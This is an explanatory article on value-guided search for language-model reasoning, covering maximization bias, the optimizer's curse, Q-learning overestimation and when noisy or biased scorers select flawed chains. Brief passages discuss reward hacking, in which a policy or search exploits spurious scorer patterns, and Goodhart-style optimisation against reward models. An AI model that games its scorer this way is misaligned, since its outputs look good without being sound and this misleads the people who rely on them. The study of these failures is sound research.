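# Overestimated values in step-by-step reasoning, and whether they favour flawed chains

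## What is value-guided reasoning?

Value-guided reasoning is a family of methods for improving the answers of a language model, a program that writes text one word-piece (a token) at a time. The model works through a problem in written steps, while a second network scores each partial solution. The model continues the partial solutions with high scores and drops the others. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to gain a later reward. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero had already combined search with a network that estimates how promising a position is.

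A modest model often produces a good solution somewhere among many attempts, so a decent way of telling good beginnings from bad ones is very useful. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a small DeepSeek model 256 attempts per problem on four sets of competition mathematics. A majority vote over the final answers got 39.7% right on average. Search with a trained value network, followed by a vote weighted by that network's scores, got 45.7%.

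### Reasoning as a decision process

Take a small problem. A 64-litre tank holds 16 litres of water; what percentage of the tank is full? The answer is 25%.

A chain is a sequence of written steps that ends in an answer, and a prefix is the question plus any steps the model has written so far. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state and the next step is the action. Each transition is deterministic and appends the step to the prefix. The reward is 1 if the chain ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps. The policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over next steps. *Q∗: Improving Multi-step Reasoning for LLMs with Deliberative Planning* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sets up mathematical reasoning this way, and for programming problems it gives the reward of 1 when the code passes all its tests.

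Researchers choose how long a step is. Wang, Deng and colleagues treat one line as a step in mathematics and 24 tokens as a step in code. Wang, Zhou and colleagues use blocks of 4,096 tokens, because long reasoning traces have no obvious step boundaries, while *Hista and Numca* (2026) treats every token as an action. In each case, steps only add text, so the prefixes form a tree in which each has exactly one parent, and a step can be identified by the prefix it produces.

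Suppose the policy can open the tank problem in four ways. The numbers are invented, for illustration.

| First step | Valid? | Chance that the policy writes it | Chance that the policy then reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 16/64 = 1/4, dividing both numbers by 16 | yes | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B: 16/64 = 8/32, halving both numbers | yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C: 16/64 = 1/4, striking out the 6 in each number | no | 0.1 | 0.9 |
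| D: 64/16 = 4, so the tank is 4/10 full | no | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Step C simplifies 16/64 by striking out the matching digits, an elementary mistake that happens to give the right answer here.

### Two meanings of value

The last column of the table gives the value of each prefix under the current policy, V_π, which is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer if it continues from that prefix. After step A, the policy converts 1/4 to 25% nine times in ten, so the value is 0.9. Step C leaves the same fraction to convert, so I assume its value is also 0.9.

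 The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of a prefix to the values of the prefixes one step further on:

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · V_π(s + a)

Here s is an unfinished prefix, a is a possible next step, π(a | s) is the chance that the policy writes that step, and s + a is the prefix with the step appended. The value of a finished chain is its reward. The value of the tank question, before any steps are written, is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72.

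The second meaning replaces the average with a maximum. V_best is the value of a prefix if every later step is the best one available:

V_best(s) = max_a V_best(s + a)

Textbook versions of both equations also include a reward for each step and a discount factor that shrinks distant rewards. The equations here omit both because the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted. Conventions vary. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of 0, so without discounting, a value of 0 in its system means an even chance of success.

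Taken literally, V_best gives very little information about a reasoning step, because a chain can always retract its mistake and start again. Even step D has a V_best of 1 if only the final answer counts. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) uses a stricter reward, which requires valid intermediate steps as well as a correct solution. Under that reward, V_best is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. Nobody can enumerate every sentence that might come next, so Wang, Deng and colleagues take the maximum over a few steps that the policy proposes, six in their experiments. "Best continuation" then means the best of the policy's proposals, and the value of D depends on whether one of the six leads to a correction.

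### Rollouts and bootstrapping

True values are unknown, so a value network has to learn from estimates. The direct method is to sample several completions from a prefix, called rollouts, and calculate the fraction that reach the right answer. If seven of eight rollouts from step B reach the correct answer of 25%, the estimate for B is 0.875. *TPPO* (2026) uses rollout averages to estimate the quantity that a critic, a value model used in training the policy, is supposed to predict.

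Rollouts give an unbiased but noisy estimate of V_π. With a true value of 0.8 and eight rollouts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 8), or about 0.14, which is larger than the gap between A and B. Rollouts also take a lot of computation, since each one is a whole solution; *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the method's main limitations. Finally, the estimate is specific to the model that wrote the rollouts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained their value network on completions by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used it to steer models of 7 and 14 billion. Strictly, the network was predicting how well the small model would do from each prefix.

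Bootstrapping trains the estimate for one prefix towards the current estimate for a later prefix, so it doesn't need a full completion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with rollouts, which supply the complete sampled return. Suppose the policy follows step B with "8/32 = 1/4", and the network currently gives that longer prefix 0.95. Training then moves the estimate for B towards 0.95. This takes little compute and removes the random variation that later steps would have added. But if the 0.95 should have been 0.85, the training target for B is 0.10 too high.

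The choice of later prefix also determines which value is estimated. Using the step the policy actually wrote gives an estimate of V_π, while using the highest-scoring of several candidate steps gives an estimate of V_best. With the second choice, training itself takes a maximum over uncertain estimates.

### What a score can stand for

A scorer is any signal used to rank candidates, and the literature is loose about what the scores mean. Three kinds of trained network matter most:

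- A value model estimates whether a prefix will end in success.
- A process reward model, or PRM, estimates whether a particular step is correct, given the steps before it.
- An outcome reward model scores a whole answer, usually as the probability that the final result is correct.

Some systems do without a separate network and use the language model's own probabilities, or its reply when prompted to grade a step.

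Step C shows why the difference between a value model and a PRM matters. A perfect value model gives it 0.9 and a perfect PRM gives it 0. The value model also ranks C, which is invalid, above B, which is valid. That ranking is accurate because this policy does reach 25% more often from C. An invalid step can therefore outrank a valid one without any overestimation.

In practice, the two kinds overlap. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that a PRM trained on rollout results in effect learns to act as a value model. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define a PRM by step correctness but note that other researchers use the name for networks that behave like value functions. Cinquin and colleagues, for instance, treat the PRM score as the probability that some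 continuation succeeds.

This confusion matters when step scores are combined into one score for the chain. If five steps each have a 0.9 chance of being correct given the steps before them, multiplying gives a 0.59 chance that the whole chain is sound. Five value estimates of 0.9 are successive forecasts of one event, so multiplying them counts the same doubt five times. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or the minimum for those trained on direct judgements of each step. Outcome reward models are poorly suited to scoring unfinished chains. Besta and colleagues describe them as too pessimistic about intermediate steps, since a later mistake can hide that the early steps were right.

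### Three search procedures

Every search procedure turns scores into choices by taking a maximum, but procedures differ in where and how often they take it. These differences matter because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, an effect called maximization bias.

**Best-of-N** is the simplest method. The policy generates N complete chains independently, the scorer gives each one a score, and the procedure returns the chain with the highest score. The maximum is taken only once, over finished chains, so the scorer doesn't affect what the policy generates.

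**Step-level beam search** brings the scorer in earlier:

1. Sample several next steps for each prefix currently kept.
2. Score all the resulting prefixes.
3. Keep the best few and discard the rest. This is a maximum, or more exactly a top-few selection.
4. Repeat until the chains are finished, then choose among them.

On the tank problem, a beam search with perfect values under the current policy keeps A and C if it can keep only two of the four openings. It drops B, even though B is valid. The search does not return to discarded prefixes, so a low score at an early step can end a line of reasoning that would have led to a correct answer.

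The number of comparisons grows quickly. In one set-up that Cinquin and colleagues tested, the search keeps four prefixes and samples six continuations of each. Once the beam is full, that makes 24 candidates per step, or roughly 240 scores over a ten-step solution, whereas best-of-8 compares eight finished chains.

The final choice often takes another maximum by picking the finished chain with the highest score. Wang, Zhou and colleagues got much better results from a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all chains that share an answer. For example, if three chains end in 25% with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, their total of 1.6 beats a single chain that ends in 40% with a score of 0.9. The vote still picks the largest total, but a single score that is too high by chance has less effect on the result.

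**Monte Carlo tree search** keeps the whole tree and returns to it many times. Each round has four phases:

1. Selection: start at the question and move down the tree, at each branch taking the child with the highest sum of average score and exploration bonus. This is a maximum.
2. Expansion: sample one or more new steps from the policy and add them to the tree.
3. Rollout: let the policy finish the chain from there, and score the result. Some systems skip the rollout and ask a value network for an estimate instead.
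4. Backpropagation: update the visit counts and average scores of every prefix on the path back to the question.

A common form of the bonus is c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the parent, n the number of visits to the child, and c a constant. Suppose step A has an average of 0.8 after ten visits, step B has 0.7 after two, and c is 0.5. With the bonus added, A scores about 1.05 and B about 1.26, so the search tries B next despite its lower average.

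The backpropagation phase averages the scores of the chains through a step, rather than taking their maximum. If three chains through step A score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, A gets a value of 0.8, and a single outlier has less effect as visits increase. The search takes maxima in the selection phase and when choosing the final chain.

### What "flawed" can mean

The clearest case of failure is a wrong answer. The policy writes step D, converts 4/10 to 40%, and stops. The reward is 0, and anyone with the answer key can see the error. A wrong answer usually means the chain contains an invalid step, but a chain can also fail by reaching the length limit before it finishes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues label unfinished chains separately and give them a reward of 0.

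An invalid step is harder to catch when the final answer is right. Step C followed by "1/4 = 25%" receives the full reward, and no one can detect the error by checking only the answer. Such errors also occur outside digit-cancelling. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions in which a Qwen mathematics model had reached the correct answer. A substantial share contained errors in the working, and the share rose with the difficulty of the problems.

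Some chains score well because of a fault in the scorer. A network may have learned, for example, that solutions with a checking step tend to be right. It could then give a high score to a chain that reads "The tank is 40% full. Checking: this is correct", even though the chain contains no actual check. Gadetsky and colleagues call it reward hacking, the usual term, when a policy learns to exploit such spurious patterns during training. Search can find the same kind of chain without any learning, by sampling enough candidates and keeping the one with the highest score.

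A flawed chain has an invalid step, even if its answer is right. An exploitative chain scores highly because of a fault in the scorer rather than the chain's quality, and it may or may not be flawed.

When a system keeps the reasoning step with the highest estimated value, is that estimate too high, and does learning from such estimates spread the error? If so, does this lead the system to choose flawed or exploitative chains over sound ones?

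## Why is the best of several noisy estimates too high?

Suppose two candidate steps both have a true value of 0.8, and a scorer independently gives each of them either 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. Each score is unbiased, since it averages 0.8. But a system that takes the higher score gets 0.9 unless both scores are low, which happens one time in four. The higher score therefore averages 0.85, which is 0.05 too high. Choosing between the steps does no harm here, because they are equally good.

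Smith and Winkler use a two-option case like this in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) to show how much the excess depends on whether the errors are independent. If the two scores always rise and fall together, the higher one averages 0.8 and the excess disappears. If they always move in opposite directions, the higher one is always 0.9 and the excess doubles to 0.10.

### The proof

The general result needs only a few lines, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let v be the true value of a candidate and x its estimate, and assume that every estimate is right on average. Let p be the candidate that the system picks because it has the highest estimate, and let b be the candidate that is really the best. Then:

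x_p − v_p ≥ x_p − v_b ≥ x_b − v_b

The first inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than b. The second holds because no candidate has a higher estimate than p. The right-hand term averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased, so the other two average zero or more.

The middle term compares the highest estimate with the best true value. It gives the usual statement of maximization bias, that the expected maximum of unbiased estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations:

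E[max x] ≥ max E[x]

*Self-correcting Q-Learning* (Zhu and Rigotti, 2021) derives the same inequality from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. The left-hand term is the gap between the picked candidate's estimate and its own true value. It is at least as large as the gap between the highest estimate and the highest true value, because it also includes any value the system loses by picking the wrong candidate.

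The proof doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or equal amounts of noise. It works because the noise affects which candidate is p but not which is b. A candidate is more likely to become p when its error is positive.

### How large the excess is

The size does depend on the distribution. For equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by these amounts on average:

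| Number of candidates | Excess, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 24 | 1.95 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 8 to 16 adds only about a third of a standard deviation, and with the 24 candidates per step in Cinquin and colleagues' beam search, the excess is just under two standard deviations. Halving the noise, by contrast, halves the excess.

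Suppose four steps each have a true value of 0.8, and we estimate each one from eight rollouts. The standard error is about 0.14, so using the table gives a top estimate of 0.8 + 1.03 × 0.14, or about 0.95. The exact answer for counts of successes is 0.93, which is a little lower because no step can score above eight out of eight. At least one of the four steps gets a perfect score slightly more than half the time.

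The bias is largest when the candidates are equally good. When one option is clearly better, it usually has the highest estimate, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and noise of one standard deviation on each. Their 2006 figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error. As the spacing widens, the bias shrinks more slowly than they first reported. The figures below come from their 2007 correction.

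| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations | Excess | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of one standard deviation, the original paper gave an excess of 0.22 instead of 0.54. So a procedure that finds the best option nearly three times in four can still report a figure more than half a standard deviation too high.

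### The optimizer's curse

In decision analysis, consultants might estimate the value of several ways to develop an oil field and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A client who always follows such advice should expect to be disappointed on average, even if the consultants are unbiased. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse. It is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.

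Their Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, then choose by the adjusted values. Suppose the true values of candidate steps vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.14. The noise then has about twice the variance of the true values, so each estimate should get about a third of the weight. A step with an estimate of 0.9 gets an adjusted value of 0.6 + 0.3/3 = 0.7. This adjustment removes the curse if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that it's often unclear where these distributions would come from.

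The adjustment above shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so it corrects the reported value but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others.

### How bootstrapping compounds the error

Reinforcement learning had met the problem 13 years earlier, in a form that can be much worse. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of taking an action and then acting as well as possible. For a reasoning chain with no reward until the end, its training target for an unfinished prefix is:

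target = γ · max over next steps of the estimated value

γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. Each such update, called a backup, moves a value one step back towards the question. Because the target contains a maximum, the bias enters the training data.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much taking the highest of several noisy estimates inflates the result. They wanted to explain why Q-learning often failed with neural networks, even when the network could represent a good solution. A network that generalises from examples makes some error on almost every input. Thrun and Schwartz assumed that m actions were equally good, and that the errors in their estimated values were independent and spread evenly between −e and +e.

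The highest of m random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages m/(m + 1). Stretching that range to run from −e to +e gives 2e · m/(m + 1) − e, which simplifies to e(m − 1)/(m + 1). The target multiplies this by the discount factor, so the excess per backup is:

γ · e · (m − 1)/(m + 1)

With six candidate steps, errors of up to 0.1 and no discounting, the overestimate is 0.1 × 5/7, or about 0.07. Normally distributed errors with the same amount of noise would give a similar figure.

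This is the largest excess that this kind of noise can cause. The actual excess falls to zero if the best action is so far ahead that its range of error doesn't overlap with the second-best action's. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation tasks to come close to the limit, since many small movements are about equally useful, and games to stay well below it, since a position usually has few good moves. Reasoning steps probably include both cases. Several wordings of the same correct step should have almost the same value, while a correct step and a fatal mistake may have very different values.

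The excess grows with each backup. The first backup sets the earlier prefix's target 0.07 too high. At the next step back, all six candidates start from inflated values, and taking the maximum over their new errors adds another 0.07. After ten backups, the total excess is 0.71.

The table shows the average estimate for two true values, supposing that the network can't output more than 1.

| Backups | Estimate if the true value is 0.2 | Estimate if the true value is 0.5 |
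|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Without the cap, the last figure would be 1.21, which is impossible for a probability. The cap limits the total excess to 1 minus the true value. It also slows the growth of the excess before it reaches that limit, because it cuts off the upward errors that would have been selected by taking the maximum.

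This sum describes a bad case, because it assumes six equally good candidates at every step, the same inherited excess in each, and fresh, independent errors each time. The last assumption fails in real networks. If a network overrates every solution written in a certain style, and all six candidates share that style, taking the maximum adds no further error, although the backup still passes on the shared error. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that a network's errors are generally not independent and that the effect is hard to quantify. The sum also leaves out correction by real outcomes, which pull the estimates nearest the end of a chain towards the truth.

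Still, their experiments showed that the inflation can be large. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, using several kinds of function approximator. One of these, a network with no upper limit on its output, learned values that often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. The most successful approximator learned well at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98 and above.

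They attribute that failure to overestimation outweighing discounting. Values should rise as the robot approaches the goal, because discounting lowers the value of positions further away. Repeated overestimation raises those values, and if it outweighs discounting, a distant position can look better than a nearer one. With six actions and errors of up to 0.1, their formula predicts failure once the discount factor exceeds about 0.93. The result doesn't transfer directly to reasoning, because a chain of text can't return to an earlier prefix as a robot can return to an earlier position. But reasoning systems commonly use no discounting, so they lack the effect that would have counteracted the overestimation.

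### Later measurements

Van Hasselt (2010) drew attention to the problem again in *Double Q-learning*. The paper describes the effect of the maximum in Q-learning as overlooked, credits Smith and Winkler with a proof of the bias, and doesn't cite Thrun and Schwartz. In its best-known demonstration, a roulette player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave, which earns nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule of learning rates brought this down to about $9.60, still far too high for a losing bet.

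The range was narrow, so a few extreme estimates did not cause the overestimation. The overestimation also wasn't the useful optimism that makes a learner try unfamiliar actions, because that optimism should fade with experience.

Overestimation is especially bad in roulette because every bet leads back to the same table. An inflated value for the next bet raises the target for the current one, which in turn inflates the value of later bets. With van Hasselt's discount factor of 0.95, an excess that recurs at every update can build up to 20 times its original size. A reasoning chain never returns to an earlier prefix, so its length limits the number of backups. But a network uses the same weights for all prefixes, so raising the estimate for one can also raise the estimates for others, including later ones, which creates an indirect loop.

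Overestimation doesn't require random rewards either. In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) trained a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, a task with deterministic rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best achievable value from the start was about 181, and the network's estimate was too high by 1,459. Lowering the discount factor to 0.97 cut the excess to about 3.5, against a true value of about 34. The network balanced the pole well even with the larger error, so overestimation on this scale needn't lead to poor choices of action.

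### When Q-learning prefers the worse branch

A standard textbook example shows how the bias can affect a choice. An agent starts in state A. If it goes right, the episode ends with a reward of 0. If it goes left, it reaches state B, where it can choose among many actions. Each action ends the episode with a random reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left is a mistake because it loses 0.1 on average.

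If B has ten actions and the agent has tried each once, the highest of the ten estimates averages −0.1 + 1.54, or 1.44. Q-learning uses that maximum as the value of going left. After 100 tries of each action, the noise in each average falls to 0.1, but the highest still averages about 0.05, which is above the 0 for going right. The agent needs roughly 240 tries of each action before the average maximum drops below zero.

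The usual version of the example fixes the learning rate at 0.1, so each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. Old rewards fade from the estimate, so if the agent tried every action equally often, the noise in each estimate would settle at about 0.23 instead of shrinking to zero. The highest of the ten estimates would then stay near 0.25. In practice the agent mostly tries the action with the highest estimate, and these extra tries tend to bring an inflated estimate down.

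The measured behaviour reflects both effects. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so even an agent that knew the right answer would go left in 5% of episodes. Averaged over 10,000 runs, Q-learning goes left much more often than right early in training. This preference then fades, but after 300 episodes the agent still goes left in noticeably more than 5% of episodes. Zhu and Rigotti reran the example, also over 10,000 runs, to test their own correction to Q-learning.

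In *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning*, Weng, He and colleagues (2020) changed the layout so that going left leads at random to one of eight other states, each with two noisy actions. Q-learning was again likely to prefer left early in training. They then raised the number of side states to a billion and replaced the table of values with a small neural network. In that version, Q-learning no longer seemed to show maximization bias, though it still did worse than Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's proposed remedy. A likely reason the bias seemed to disappear is that the network couldn't store a separate noisy estimate for each state and had to average over many of them. A value model for reasoning also pools information across prefixes, so calculations that treat every estimate as separate may overstate its bias.

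### Learning without a maximum

The bias comes from taking the maximum, so a method that evaluates a fixed policy avoids it. The target for V_π is a weighted average of the estimates for the possible next steps, so if those estimates are right on average, the target is too.

If we add independent errors of up to 0.1 either way to the values of the four openings in the tank problem, their weighted average over many repetitions is still the true value of 0.72. But the highest of the four noisy values is 0.93 on average, although the best opening is worth only 0.9.

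Training on the single step that the policy wrote is also safe, because the policy didn't use the value estimates to choose it, so overestimated steps were no more likely to be selected. Rollouts are safer still, since they don't use later estimates. For Q-learning, Thrun and Schwartz suggested a target that mixes estimates with observed rewards, which they expected to reduce the overestimation.

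Bootstrapping for a fixed policy still passes errors back to earlier prefixes, but estimates that are too low have as much influence as those that are too high. If a network systematically overrates certain solutions, that bias remains, but it does not come from taking a maximum.

A value model trained this way can also produce inflated scores during search. If a beam search scores six continuations and keeps the highest, that score is too high on average. But as long as nobody uses it as a training target, the excess doesn't carry over to the next selection, which uses new estimates.

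## When does an inflated value change which chain is chosen?

An inflated score changes the choice only if it lifts a worse candidate above a better one. If a scorer adds 0.3 to every candidate, the order stays the same and the search picks the same step. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that Q-learning values that are all too high by the same amount should not make the policy any worse.

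Take a sound step with true value v_s and a flawed step with a lower true value v_f, and call the errors in their scores e_s and e_f. The search prefers the flawed step when:

e_f − e_s > v_s − v_f

When two chains are compared, any error that their estimated values share cancels out, so the size of the inflation is a poor guide to the harm. The value estimate of Wagenbach and Sabatelli's network was 1,459 too high, and the network still balanced the pole. But in some of the Atari games van Hasselt and colleagues studied, the program's scores dropped when its overestimation began.

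Even fairly uniform inflation can affect the choice of chain in two ways. First, probabilities are capped at 1, which can squeeze high estimates together. In the earlier example of ten backups, the cap shrank the gap between the two estimates from 0.30 to 0.09. Their order stayed the same, but a much smaller error could now reverse it. Second, if a search compares short prefixes with long ones, the short ones may look too good because their values have inherited inflation from more backups. Beam search should largely avoid this problem because it compares prefixes with the same number of steps, which should have inherited similar amounts of inflation.

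### Equal noise

Suppose the true quality of chains follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds independent normal noise with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 points.

Half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences in quality, so the chosen chain's true quality is 1.25 above average and the other 1.25 of its lead is luck. This is Smith and Winkler's adjustment with a weight of one half. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same rule to systems that repeatedly adopt the best-scoring change to themselves.

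| Candidates | Score of the chosen chain | Its true quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Here, inflation and true quality both rise as candidates are added, even though the scorer puts one in four pairs of chains in the wrong order. With 16 candidates, a perfect scorer would reach 1.77. The noise lowers the chosen chain's quality by about half a standard deviation, but the choice is still much better than a random one.

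Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version of this for answers that are either right or wrong. If the noise is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows, and it approaches 100%, though very slowly.

### Unequal noise

Now suppose that sound steps have a true value of 0.6 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, while flawed steps have a true value of 0.4 and noise of 0.2. Every score is still right on average, so the scorer has no general preference for flawed steps. Write m for the average highest of n standard normal draws. With n steps of each kind, the expected best scores are:

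best sound score = 0.6 + 0.05m

best flawed score = 0.4 + 0.2m

The flawed score is higher when 0.15m exceeds 0.2, so m must be above 1.33. With six draws of each, m is 1.27, and with seven it is 1.35, so the flawed score first becomes higher at seven.

| Steps of each kind | Best sound score | Best flawed score | Chance that the top step is flawed | Average true value of the top step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
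| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 17% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 36% | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 49% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 71% | 0.46 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 97% | 0.41 |

A random pick from this pool would have an average value of 0.50. The search does no better than that with seven of each kind, and it does worse with 16 of each.

Comparing the two bell curves shows why. If sound and flawed steps are equally common, a step that scores between 0.51 and 0.71 is more likely to be sound. One that scores above 0.71 is more likely to be flawed, because sound steps almost never score that high. The problem remains when flawed steps are rarer, but it starts at a higher score. If only one step in ten is flawed, a step has to score above 0.76 before it is more likely to be flawed than sound. About one step in 250 scores that high, compared with about one in 29 scoring above 0.71 in the equal mix, so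 the search needs many more candidates before it goes wrong.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result that if the noise is normal but its spread depends on quality, best-of-N with enough candidates ends up choosing answers from the quality level with the widest noise, even if that is the worst level. They also simulated six scorers that were noisiest on the worst answers, choosing from up to 512 candidates. In four of the six, the quality of the chosen answer rose at first and then clearly fell as the number of candidates grew. One of those four put about 83% of pairs in the right order. The equal-noise scorer above gets only 75% right but never fails, so accuracy on pairs isn't enough to tell whether a scorer will fail.

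If the scores on sound steps were noisier, the effect would favour those steps instead. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which reviews selection problems in many fields, notes that a selector that ignores differences in noise generally picks too few from the less noisy group.

Noise from rollouts alone can't produce the reversal. Suppose a sound step leads to the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time, and each gets eight rollouts. The flawed step has the noisier estimate, with a standard error of 0.18 against 0.11. But the sound step gets a perfect eight out of eight 43% of the time and the flawed step only 0.4% of the time, so a perfect score is still strong evidence for the sound step. Whatever the two success rates, the step with the higher rate is more likely to get a perfect score, provided both get the same number of rollouts. A reversal must therefore have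 another source, most obviously a trained network's errors on unfamiliar text.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

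They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, and ask what the average quality is among outputs whose score exceeds a threshold t. As t rises, that average falls back to the average for all outputs if these conditions hold:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stricter form of heavy-tailed. Roughly, when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them is huge by itself.
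- Large values of V are much rarer than large values of X. The ratio of their tail probabilities must shrink faster than 1/t.

In the limit, choosing by score is then no better than choosing at random. But average quality rises without limit as the threshold rises if quality has no upper bound and the errors are independent of quality and have tails thinner than any exponential.

Suppose a sound chain has quality 1, a flawed chain has quality 0, and a chain scores 10. The chain is either sound with an error of 9 or flawed with an error of 10. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the chain is almost certainly sound. If they instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely. At a score of 100, the ratio under the t distribution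 falls to 1.04, so the score gives almost no information about quality.

Gui and colleagues calculate that with this t distribution, and half of all answers correct, best-of-N accuracy peaks at 11 candidates and then falls back towards 50%, but not below it. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of quality therefore cancels the benefit of choosing, but it doesn't favour flawed chains over sound ones.

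Kwa and colleagues also prove a result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn a high score from a learned reward model, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. This distance is usually measured by KL divergence. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the original. For example, a policy might behave normally except that, one time in a thousand, it writes an output with a reward above 10,000, which adds at least 10 to the average. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, the policy's outputs are on average no better than before. The theorem holds even if the errors depend on quality, but it only shows that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

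Keeping scores between 0 and 1 prevents heavy-tailed errors. This helps when training on average reward, and Kwa and colleagues recommend it where it's suitable. But squashing raw scores into that range doesn't change which chain best-of-N picks, because the candidates stay in the same order.

Heavy tails are not the most likely problem in practice, though. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to 30,000 random token strings, and the rewards that one of them gave to 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The distributions mostly looked normal, with one ambiguous case, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found no extreme rewards. These models scored whole texts, so models that score individual steps could behave differently. Even so, earlier work had found that optimizing hard against a reward model eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues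 think this happens because real errors depend on quality, which breaks the independence assumption. In a footnote, they give an example where the errors average zero at every quality level and have light tails, yet optimization does not improve true quality because only the mediocre outputs have any error.

### Systematic error

The errors so far have been random, but a scorer can also overvalue some feature of the text, such as fluency, every time it appears. Suppose it adds a bonus b to fluent chains and makes no other errors. A fluent flawed chain then beats a sound chain that isn't fluent if b exceeds the difference in their true values. It never beats a fluent sound chain, because both get the bonus.

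So the effect of a large bonus also depends on whether the pool contains sound chains with the same feature. Suppose sound chains are worth 0.6 and flawed ones 0.4, both are equally likely to be drawn, and the bonus is 0.3. Half of the flawed chains are fluent. The table shows how often a flawed chain is chosen.

| Candidates | Half of sound chains are fluent | 2% of sound chains are fluent | No sound chain is fluent |
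|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 26% | 66% | 69% |
| 16 | 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 64 | under 1% | 53% | 100% |
| 256 | under 1% | 8% | 100% |

If fluency is equally common among sound and flawed chains, the bonus for it does little damage once there are enough candidates. If fluency is rare among sound chains, adding candidates first makes a flawed choice more likely, then less likely as a fluent sound chain eventually turns up. Flawed chains keep winning as candidates are added only if they have a bonus-earning feature that sound chains can't match. When the feature varies by degree, this requires the bonus for the most extreme flawed chain to exceed the bonus for the most extreme sound chain by more than the gap in true value.

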